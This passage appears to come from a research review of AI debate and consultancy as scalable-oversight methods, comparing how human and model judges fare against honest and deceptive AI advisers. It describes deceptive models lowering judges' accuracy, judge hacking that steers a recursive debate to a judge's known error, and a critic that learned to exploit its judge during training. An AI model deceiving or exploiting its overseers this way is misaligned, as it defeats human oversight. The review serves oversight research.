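The truth advantage was larger among people who felt sure of their answers. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, where the adviser's earlier record could not distort the comparison between true and false answers. They estimated a truth advantage of about one percentage point for people who started out 50% confident and about 17 points for those who started out 90% confident. The difference arose mainly because confidence made people who were right less likely to change their minds. Between those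 two confidence levels, the chance of giving up a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of giving up a wrong one fell only from 83% to 77%.

A confident listener brings their own objections, so in a sense these people acted as the missing opponent. Their objections held up better when they were right than when they were wrong. Of the one-sided results, this seems to come closest to supporting the idea that lies are easier to refute than truths. The truth's advantage also seems to depend on discussion. In one experiment, it was absent among participants who saw only the adviser's answer, with no argument.

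There are two reasons to be cautious about this truth advantage. First, the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a falsehood. They did so in 8% of conversations in which they defended a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which they defended a true one. For example, one question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5. When Jones and colleagues left out the conversations with concessions, the link with confidence remained, but the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Second, the true answers were also the ones the models would have given if asked directly. The models may argue better for what they would say anyway, in which case the advantage would disappear on questions they get wrong.

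The bigger problem for oversight is that the truth had no advantage on questions the judge knew little about, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for. A judge also can't rely on feeling sure, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### From one speaker to two

These experiments don't settle what happens in a debate, where the outcome depends on how well each side's case withstands the other's attacks.

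Suppose a judge is undecided between a true and a false answer, so the log-odds are 0. Either side, speaking alone, shifts the log-odds by 1.4 in its own favor, which gives it an 80% chance of winning the judge over. An experiment on one-sided persuasion would therefore find no advantage for the true answer.

If both sides speak and their effects cancel, the log-odds return to 0 and the judge picks the truth 50% of the time. The honest side's rebuttal might instead remove 70% of the false case, while the dishonest side's rebuttal removes only 30% of the true case. The true case then keeps 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 and the false case keeps 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. The difference is 0.56, so the judge picks the truth 64% of the time. If the two percentages were swapped, the judge would pick the truth only 36% of the time. All three outcomes are compatible with the same one-sided result.

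More generally, let T and F be the strength of the true and false cases when each side speaks alone. Let h be the share of the false case that the honest side can remove, and d the share of the true case that the dishonest side can remove. For an undecided judge, the log-odds in favour of the truth are then

T(1 − d) − F(1 − h).

The experiments described so far estimate T and F, but the central claim of debate is mostly about the rebuttal rates, h and d. With the rates in the example, the truth could win even if the false case were much more persuasive than the true one when neither was rebutted. The false side would have to convince a lone listener about 96% of the time, instead of 80%, to win half the debates.

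The formula simplifies by assuming that the effects of the two cases can be added together and by ignoring the words each side spends on rebuttal. A judge may also start out with an opinion. If the judge in the example begins by giving the truth a 25% chance, the same debate raises this only to 37%, so the judge will still usually rule for the false answer.

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments removed more than the whole effect of the false case, but this result may overstate h because conditions were unusually good for the honest side. The researchers had told participants that the AI might have misled them, the correcting model could read the persuader's instructions, and nobody defended the conspiracy against the correction. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also gave a correction to people who had heard the case against their theory, and the effect of that case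 survived. This doesn't provide an estimate of d, because the correcting model was looking for false claims, not trying to restore belief in the conspiracy. Measuring d would have required a second model that attacked the accurate case by any means it could, which the experiment did not include.

The experiments refute the idea that falsehood is inherently unpersuasive. Ordinary listeners moved about as far towards false answers as towards true ones, even when they could ask questions and stood to earn money by being right. Anyone who expects debate to work because people can generally sense the truth needs a different reason. The experiments didn't test the claim about refutation, because no opponent was there to reply.

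The listeners in these experiments were students, online workers and survey respondents, whereas a developer using debate could select and train its judges. It isn't obvious which traits to select for. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, though only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

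Jones and colleagues also paid nothing for correct answers, so their participants had little reason to try hard. That can't be the whole explanation, since Liu and colleagues did pay and deceptive Claude still lowered accuracy by 15 points. The topics may also matter. People may hold on to a political opinion for reasons unrelated to the arguments, and a quiz question takes only a few sentences to settle, unlike a long proof or a large piece of software. A debate judge also knows that two sides are competing, while most of these listeners thought they were talking to an adviser or a partner. A warning might make people more sceptical, but that would help them judge correctly only if they became more sceptical of falsehoods in particular.

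### Oversight by a single adviser

The results apply much more directly to consultancy, where the AI has no opponent, which is effectively the setup of the quiz by Liu and colleagues. The two accuracies with Claude, 82.4% and 55.1%, average about 69%, slightly below the 70.2% scored by people who had no help. With DeepSeek the average is about 71%, compared with 75.3% without help. Carro and colleagues found something similar in their 2026 experiment on scientific topics, where human judges improved after a debate but not after consultancy.

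On the figures for Claude, people do better with the adviser than alone once it argues for the right answer on more than about 55% of questions. That is a low threshold for a capable model, which helps explain why people find AI advice useful. But oversight is meant to catch the remaining errors, and when the adviser argued for a wrong answer, people did worse than they would have alone. The same problem applies to a rater who scores a model's answer after reading only the model's own explanation, or a manager who relies on an AI agent's report of its own work.

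An overseer might hope to learn from experience which advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the adviser consistently right or consistently wrong in the first four conversations. In their third experiment, the adviser then tried to talk participants out of the correct answer they were most sure of. When participants were shown the right answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record succeeded 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback and ended with a question participants were unsure about, the rates were 90% and 89%.

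An overseer who cannot check the answers is in the same position as the people who got no feedback. In the second experiment, these people estimated that the bad adviser had made incorrect statements more often than the good one, but followed its advice just as readily.

Even with feedback, people could not tell why an adviser was wrong. After four wrong answers in a row, participants in the first experiment were about equally inclined to think that the adviser was making honest mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that it had been told to mislead them (5.9). An overseer in the same position could see that a model was unreliable without knowing whether it was working against them.

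## What changes when an opponent can answer

Debate experiments measure the effect of an opponent by comparing judges who read a debate with judges who talked to a single consultant or had no help.

### Early debates that made no difference

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short excerpts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could open the story, but at about 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time. Depending on the question, they saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made them more accurate. Adding the arguments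 brought no further gain, and accuracy was highest when workers had the excerpts without the arguments.

The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In one story, a machine is carrying people to its masters and wants them to arrive unharmed. The dishonest side claimed that the masters were bounty hunters, and the honest side replied that the story never mentions any. Sixteen judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. When the scoring gave them little reason to abstain, they were right 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds of argument, compared with 74.8% when they had only the story and the excerpts. The difference could easily be chance.

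These results are weaker evidence against debate than they look, because the judges could search the story themselves and, even without the arguments, had excerpts chosen by both sides. The experiments show that arguments added little to the evidence judges already had, but they don't show how debate would affect a judge who could get the evidence only through the debate.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

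Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and recruited stronger debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. In the 413 sessions they collected, either people or GPT-4 argued, and a person always judged. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, compared with 74% after consultancy with a person. They also decided sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4. A human consultant who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. The evidence for a gain is not very strong, because a gap this large would still turn up about one time in 25 if debate made no difference. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy only after months of collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed during that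 time.

When GPT-4 argued, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 argued so unconvincingly for wrong answers that judges in consultancy did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). An opponent could therefore add little. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent. It often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges rated it much worse than people at responding to the other side.

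Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They used a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, and best-of-N sampling with 16 drafts of each argument. Their 21 human judges had passed a training phase.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. People did no better when they could question the debaters during the debate than when they only read the transcript.

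Khan and colleagues also examined what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four language models, mainly by varying how many drafts each argument was chosen from. The debaters competed before a GPT-4-Turbo judge, and each received two chess-style ratings, one for defending true answers and one for defending false ones. The ratings for true answers were higher, and the gap was wider for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

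When a debater faces a copy of itself, its chance of winning depends only on this gap between the Elo ratings of the honest and dishonest sides. If the honest side is rated G points higher, it should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−G/400)), which is 76% for a gap of 200 points. In debates between copies of the same model, the judge was more accurate when the model was more persuasive.

In consultancy, the same kind of optimisation made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that it helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. They suggest that models trained to be honest start out worse at arguing for falsehoods and so have more room to improve. The consultancy format accounts for part of the decline, since a judge who is always persuaded by the consultant is right only 50% of the time. The rise in accuracy under debate is more informative because the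 format doesn't guarantee it, and two equally improved debaters could have cancelled each other out.

The result still depends on favourable conditions. Judges could trust the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. The models' honesty training may also have put the dishonest side at a disadvantage.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) went beyond hidden texts by using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge and debaters saw the same material. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were language models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

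Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with no help was much less favourable. When there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but the judges did better still when they could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
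- Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after reading a debate between two copies of itself.

More persuasive debaters also made less difference than in Khan and colleagues' study, raising accuracy where there was a hidden article but hardly at all elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues suspect that model judges are at a disadvantage because they have been trained to answer questions directly, not to weigh debates. If so, training them to judge debates could improve the results.

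They also looked at what happens when the AI chooses which answer to defend, using the sessions in which it defended the answer it would have given if asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, the judge was about as likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

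Because the AI was usually right, judges could lose more accuracy by rejecting more of its correct answers than they gained by catching more of its wrong ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall after this open form of consultancy than after a debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate after either, and weaker judges were less accurate after a debate.

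But a judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. If the AI is right on 84 questions out of 100, a judge who always agrees with it is 84% accurate but rewards right and wrong answers alike. Another judge rejects 8 of the 16 wrong answers, along with 12 of the 84 right ones. That judge is only 80% accurate, but rewards 86% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so training can favor right answers. The second judge is clearly better for training, although the first might be preferable for an adviser that people consult once.

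### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people have firm views about COVID-19, unlike an unread science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about it, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. The judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with GPT-4o as either a consultant or two debaters, and then answered again. There were 448 consultant sessions and 448 debate sessions.

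Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and debate's two-point advantage for them could be due to chance.

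Among mainstream judges, debate's advantage came almost entirely from keeping right answers. They switched from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions in either format, but from right to wrong in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against their correct answer, these judges abandoned it about 60% of the time. Having an opponent in the debate prevented many such switches. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with model judges, so they could not compare people with different beliefs about the climate.

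In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics and recruited 507 people, about a hundred for each of five conditions. Roughly half held a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two specific claims, read one debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was no real change.

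The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the lower starting point makes it look more impressive than it is. Someone who gives up a false belief and then guesses will be right half the time, and with about a hundred judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate weakened false beliefs than that it led people to the truth.

Model judges did not benefit in the same way. With no belief assigned to them in advance, most were already right on most questions:

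| Model judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so arguments of either kind seem to have impaired its judgment.

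In another version, Carro and colleagues instructed the model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate rarely corrected the judges with false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. This result is hard to interpret because the judges were told to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

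### Hearing the other side and hearing it reply

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and the two sides can attack each other's arguments. Double consultancy separates these effects by giving the judge one consultant's case for each answer without letting either consultant see the other's case.

Double consultancy is the case where both rebuttal rates, h and d, are zero in the earlier formula for a judge who hears both sides, T(1 − d) − F(1 − h). If lies are easier to refute than truths, debate should do better than double consultancy.

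Experiments have found little evidence that rebuttals help judges. They did not help in the second study by Parrish and colleagues. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that, with trained debaters, judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later speeches from their proposer-critic debates made no measurable difference either. However, their critic had read the proposer's solution before giving its first speech, so that speech was already a reply.

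The most direct comparison, and the least encouraging, is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. Each model defended its own answer, so the one defending the wrong answer was sincerely mistaken. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. On average, they were right 57.0% of the time after double consultancy and 49.2% after a five-turn debate.

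The harm was concentrated in the harder questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy averaged 56% for double consultancy and 57% for debate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a still harder test, it averaged 55% for double consultancy and 38% for debate. The replies there seem to have weakened the true case more than the false one. A judge who knew which model was usually better could have beaten both formats overall by always siding with that model, with an accuracy of about 65%.

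Jiang and colleagues got the best result, 62.1%, by telling the two models to find the source of their disagreement together and letting them change their answers. But they assume that the models cooperate in good faith, and an overseer can't assume that about a system that may be trying to mislead. Their results therefore give more reason to be cautious about debate than to replace it with their method.

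Most of the measured benefit of debate seems to come from hearing a second case, and very little from the exchange that follows. This is some evidence against the idea behind debate, that lies are easier to refute than to tell. It doesn't rule the idea out, since training might make models better at rebuttal, or discourage false claims that an opponent could answer.

### Missing information, false beliefs and the capability gap

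The results may be mixed because debate works by giving judges information they lack. This fits the large gains when the text is hidden from the judge and the small or absent gains when the judge can see everything. It would also explain why people gained more than most models in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. The people knew little about the topics, whereas the models' training data probably included the relevant facts.

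But debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, although in one of them the gain shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic might point to an input that makes a program fail, which the judge could have found but hadn't. Missing information explains these results only if it includes things the judge could have worked out but didn't.

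The idea that debate works mainly by correcting false beliefs has less support. Judges in the experiments with hidden stories had hardly any beliefs to correct, yet they gained the most. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer corrected it in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it was better at stopping people from being talked out of true ones.

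A third possibility is that debate helps only when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. The 2024 results from Kenton and colleagues suggest this, since both the weakest judge and the judge that was equal to the debaters did worse with debate than alone. Carro and colleagues tentatively read their model results the same way. But their human judges, who were presumably furthest behind the debaters on these topics, did gain from debate. And in the COVID-19 experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after a debate, about the same as GPT-4o (69.8%), which was also the debater.

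The five pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues offer a better check, because we know how many problems each model could solve alone:

| Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | Yes |
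| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | Yes |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in general ability, yet debate helped only one of them. Debate also helped the pair with by far the widest gap. So the size of the gap doesn't predict whether debate helps, at least in this small sample.

In the pairs where debate helped, two conditions held. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. In samples of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, Elasky and colleagues found that the model had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more.

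These conditions would also explain why debate sometimes helps most when the capability gap between judge and debaters is in a middle range. A judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a very weak judge can't check what they say. But debate can still work across a wide gap if a debater finds something easy to verify, such as a quotation or a failing input, and it can fail across a small gap if checking the argument takes the same expertise as producing it.

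Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before relying on debate for a new kind of task, but the test requires problems with known answers.

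## Whether the judge recognises a correct refutation

A judge can still reach the wrong verdict after the honest side has found the flaw in a false answer and stated it in a sentence or two. The judge may overlook the refutation, fail to follow it, or understand it and prefer the false answer anyway. Two groups of researchers reviewed their judges' wrong verdicts to look for the causes.

### What caused the wrong verdicts

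Michael et al. and Khan et al. counted the causes of wrong verdicts by human judges who could not see the story. These are some of the causes, as shares of the wrong verdicts in each format. One verdict could have several causes.

| Cause | Study | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | Michael and colleagues | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge | Michael and colleagues | 24% | 29% |
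| Judge went by superficial behaviour | Michael and colleagues | 8% | 13% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Michael and colleagues | 52% | – |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | Khan and colleagues | 13% | 67% |
| Debate was hard to follow | Khan and colleagues | 1% | 9% |

Withheld evidence was the largest cause of error in consultancy, and Khan and colleagues also found it to be by far the most common. A judge who sees no evidence against the consultant's answer can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Nobody offered these judges a refutation, so their errors were not failures to recognise one. In debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage.

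In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the most common error in the table was that the honest side made a clear argument and the judge didn't take it in. This happened partly because judges, who lost a little of their score with every round, often stopped too early. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round after the first, or after any large change of mind, or paying them more for being right.

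The main problem in Khan and colleagues' study arose before the judge's decision, because the honest side often failed to quote the passage that would have settled the question. The debaters may explain the difference between the studies. Most of the people arguing in Michael and colleagues' study were practised competitive debaters, whereas Khan and colleagues used language models from 2023. Better debaters should choose better quotations, but a judge could still overlook them.

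Both tallies cover only the wrong verdicts, so neither shows how often judges accept a correct refutation. Human judges presumably accepted many, since they were right after 84% of debates between people in one study and 88% of AI debates in the other. To measure the rate, researchers would also have to count the debates in which the honest side named the flaw and won.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

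Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at how judges respond to criticism. They used 976 competition programming problems, where a solution is correct if it meets the specification and passes hidden tests. They also used 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and apply it to a new grid. The critic first said whether it agreed with the proposer's solution and why, and two rounds of speeches followed.

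Debate helped in the three pairs of models where the critic was the better classifier and the judge checked its claims. In one of the other two pairs (gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B), the critic was slightly worse at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other (Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B), the critic was less than one percentage point better than such a judge.

The critic has to know something that the judge doesn't. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them is not enough. All the debaters solved between 60% and 74% of the problems and scored higher, between 76% and 91%, when checking solutions, but in two pairs this did not help the judge.

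To see which judges checked, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done some verification of its own, such as tracing a program through an example:

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
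| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The first three judges, whose verdicts improved, kept checking when a critic spoke. The last two checked much less and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. For these two, the critic's opinion replaced their own work and was no better.

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often under both. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongly accepted solutions the more harmful error in training, because rewarding them teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve when judging alone. The critic's opening led it to accept 33 percentage points more of the correct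 solutions, but also 9 points more of the wrong ones.

Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening speech. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who read only that speech reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Using a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not help the judge in either Qwen pair, and Qwen3-4B did worse with two consultants than with one.

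Two further tests show what the critic contributed. In the first, Elasky and colleagues gave the programming transcripts from the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, the model that had done the debating. After consultancy, the stronger judge had a macro-F1 score of 0.81 and the original judge 0.69, but after debate they scored almost the same (0.84 and 0.83). The critic had therefore supplied roughly what a better judge could have worked out alone, which is encouraging for scalable oversight, where no better judge is available.

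The second test changed the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before ruling, which helps only if the judge can do the checking correctly. In some debates where both debaters correctly said that a solution worked, the judge invented a counterexample, made arithmetic mistakes in tracing it, and overruled them both. Removing both instructions raised the weaker judge's score after consultancy by 8 points and hardly changed its score after debate.

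### Recognising a good argument or trusting a good critic

In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and examined what happened when the critic was wrong. The table gives each judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly.

| Judge | When the critic was right | When the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
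| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Part of the fall occurs because critics make mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would also struggle alone. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic being more capable than the judge, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

This seems to conflict with the first table, in which Qwen3.5-35B did its own checking in nearly every verdict. One explanation is that the table covers only correct verdicts, so it doesn't show what the judge did when the critic misled it. A judge may also work through an example and still reach the critic's conclusion. In all three pairs that benefited, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own.

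In the mathematics results for the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy by 0.75 to 0.68, but a judge who saw only the solution also scored 0.75. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect.

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might overstate the benefit of debate, because it favours judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy was also 8 to 11 points higher for debate than for consultancy in the three programming and logic pairs where debate had helped. The commenter's second objection, which they accepted, is more serious. Their critic could agree with the proposer and was never rewarded for winning, so the commenter regarded the method as a grader with extra scaffolding and wanted a test in which the debaters really were opponents.

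A judge reaches better verdicts by following an honest, better-informed critic than by ignoring it. But if the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, a judge who trusts critics will reward false objections as readily as true ones. The evidence from Elasky and colleagues therefore supports using an honest critic much more than it supports the claim that judges can recognise a correct refutation. To test that claim directly, researchers could give judges sound and unsound criticisms of similarly difficult solutions and compare how often the judges accept each kind.

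People also defer to models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants did best when they exchanged no messages with the model, and each further turn was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy produces good scores without any ability to tell when the model is wrong, and it provides less oversight as the model becomes more capable than the person.

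In their own main experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants could spend as long as they liked checking the claims online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This shows that letting judges investigate for themselves may strengthen a false impression, but not how they respond to a refutation, since no opponent pointed out errors.

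### How a liar can use a judge's mistakes

Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but a dishonest debater can deliberately trigger an error that the judge makes consistently.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can decide. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win such a debate. Evaluations should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on the claims it is most likely to get wrong, among those a dishonest debater can bring about, rather than its average accuracy.

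The prime-counting game shows how this could happen. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. The judge, like many people, thinks 57 is prime, although it is 3 × 19. Alice gives the correct count for every range that doesn't contain 57 and adds one to every range that does. Bob has to attack the wrong count, so each halving brings the debate closer to 57. After six halvings, only 57 is left, the judge says it is prime, and Alice wins.

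Bob made no mistake, and under the same rules a judge who knew the primes would have caught Alice's lie. This judge was wrong about only one number in 64, and would have scored over 98% on a test that used each number once. But Alice chose her lie to exploit that error, and training would reward her for repeating it.

Bob might still have won if he had been allowed to say that 3 × 19 is 57, which most judges could check. So a judge's error helps a liar only if the judge still holds it after hearing the best available correction. Judges clearly do abandon some errors, since debate does change people's minds. Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a persistent error can defeat sound rules, but they don't establish how many such errors people have or how easily a trained debater would find them.

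Some evidence suggests that replies don't always cancel out manipulation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. When one side argued in a way designed to exploit a bias, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, even though the other side also spoke. But the other side's speeches were unchanged from the unmanipulated debate, so nobody pointed out the manipulation. The experiment shows that exploiting a bias can affect verdicts, but it didn't test whether a reply that pointed out the manipulation would prevent this.

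These debaters also didn't discover the biases themselves, because the researchers told them what to exploit. But Kenton and colleagues saw a critic learn to exploit its judge in their 2026 training runs, and they expect judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters.

### Allowing for errors nobody has found

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers whether a debate could work even if nobody knows where the judge's errors are. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. The critic, Bob, may choose in advance up to that share of questions on which he can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, his opponent, Alice, can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors.

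In the example, Bob would overrule the judge on 57 and win. But the rule also makes some true claims impossible to defend. If Alice had correctly said that there were 18 primes, Bob could have overruled the judge on 61, which is prime, and beaten her. She could still have shown that there are at least 17. A commenter raised the same worry about questions whose answer depends on a few specific facts, since Bob could reject the judgments about those facts.

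A judge's error rate also depends on the set of questions. A judge may be wrong about very few of the questions people normally ask, but wrong about most of those that come up once debaters have learned to steer towards its errors. Researchers can observe the second set by watching trained debaters, but by then the debaters are already exploiting those errors.

ε is also hard to estimate without an answer key. UK AISI suggests having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions, or raising the allowance until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. The second approach gives about the largest allowance at which the system still makes useful progress, which may be less than safety requires.

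### Selecting, training and studying judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell gave an early reply to worries about human judgment by treating the quality of judges as something researchers could measure and improve. They proposed experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, because AI systems of the time argued too poorly for realistic tests. Debate needs only some people to judge well, so developers could look for them, find out whether their skill carries over from one subject to another, and train others. Irving and Askell were encouraged by research on forecasting, in which some amateurs were consistently better than others and brief training improved accuracy.

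UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* turns this proposal into a list of experiments. These include testing whether developers should give more weight to verdicts from confident judges, whether extra time to reflect is worth having fewer verdicts, and which questions judges should ask the model. It also proposes testing newer debate rules with human participants and studying whether small changes to a debate produce large changes in the outcome.

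In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right in 61% of cases after reading a debate. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total. A developer could train on the confident verdicts alone, which would mean discarding most of the data. However, confidence might not remain a useful sign of correctness after debaters had learned to produce it.

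In the detective-story experiment, participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence, rather than a suspect's motive or opportunity, chose the real culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This suggests that judges could be trained to focus on physical evidence. But the finding is only a correlation, and physical evidence may have been stronger in the stories where people mentioned it. An easy test would be to tell some judges to look for physical evidence first.

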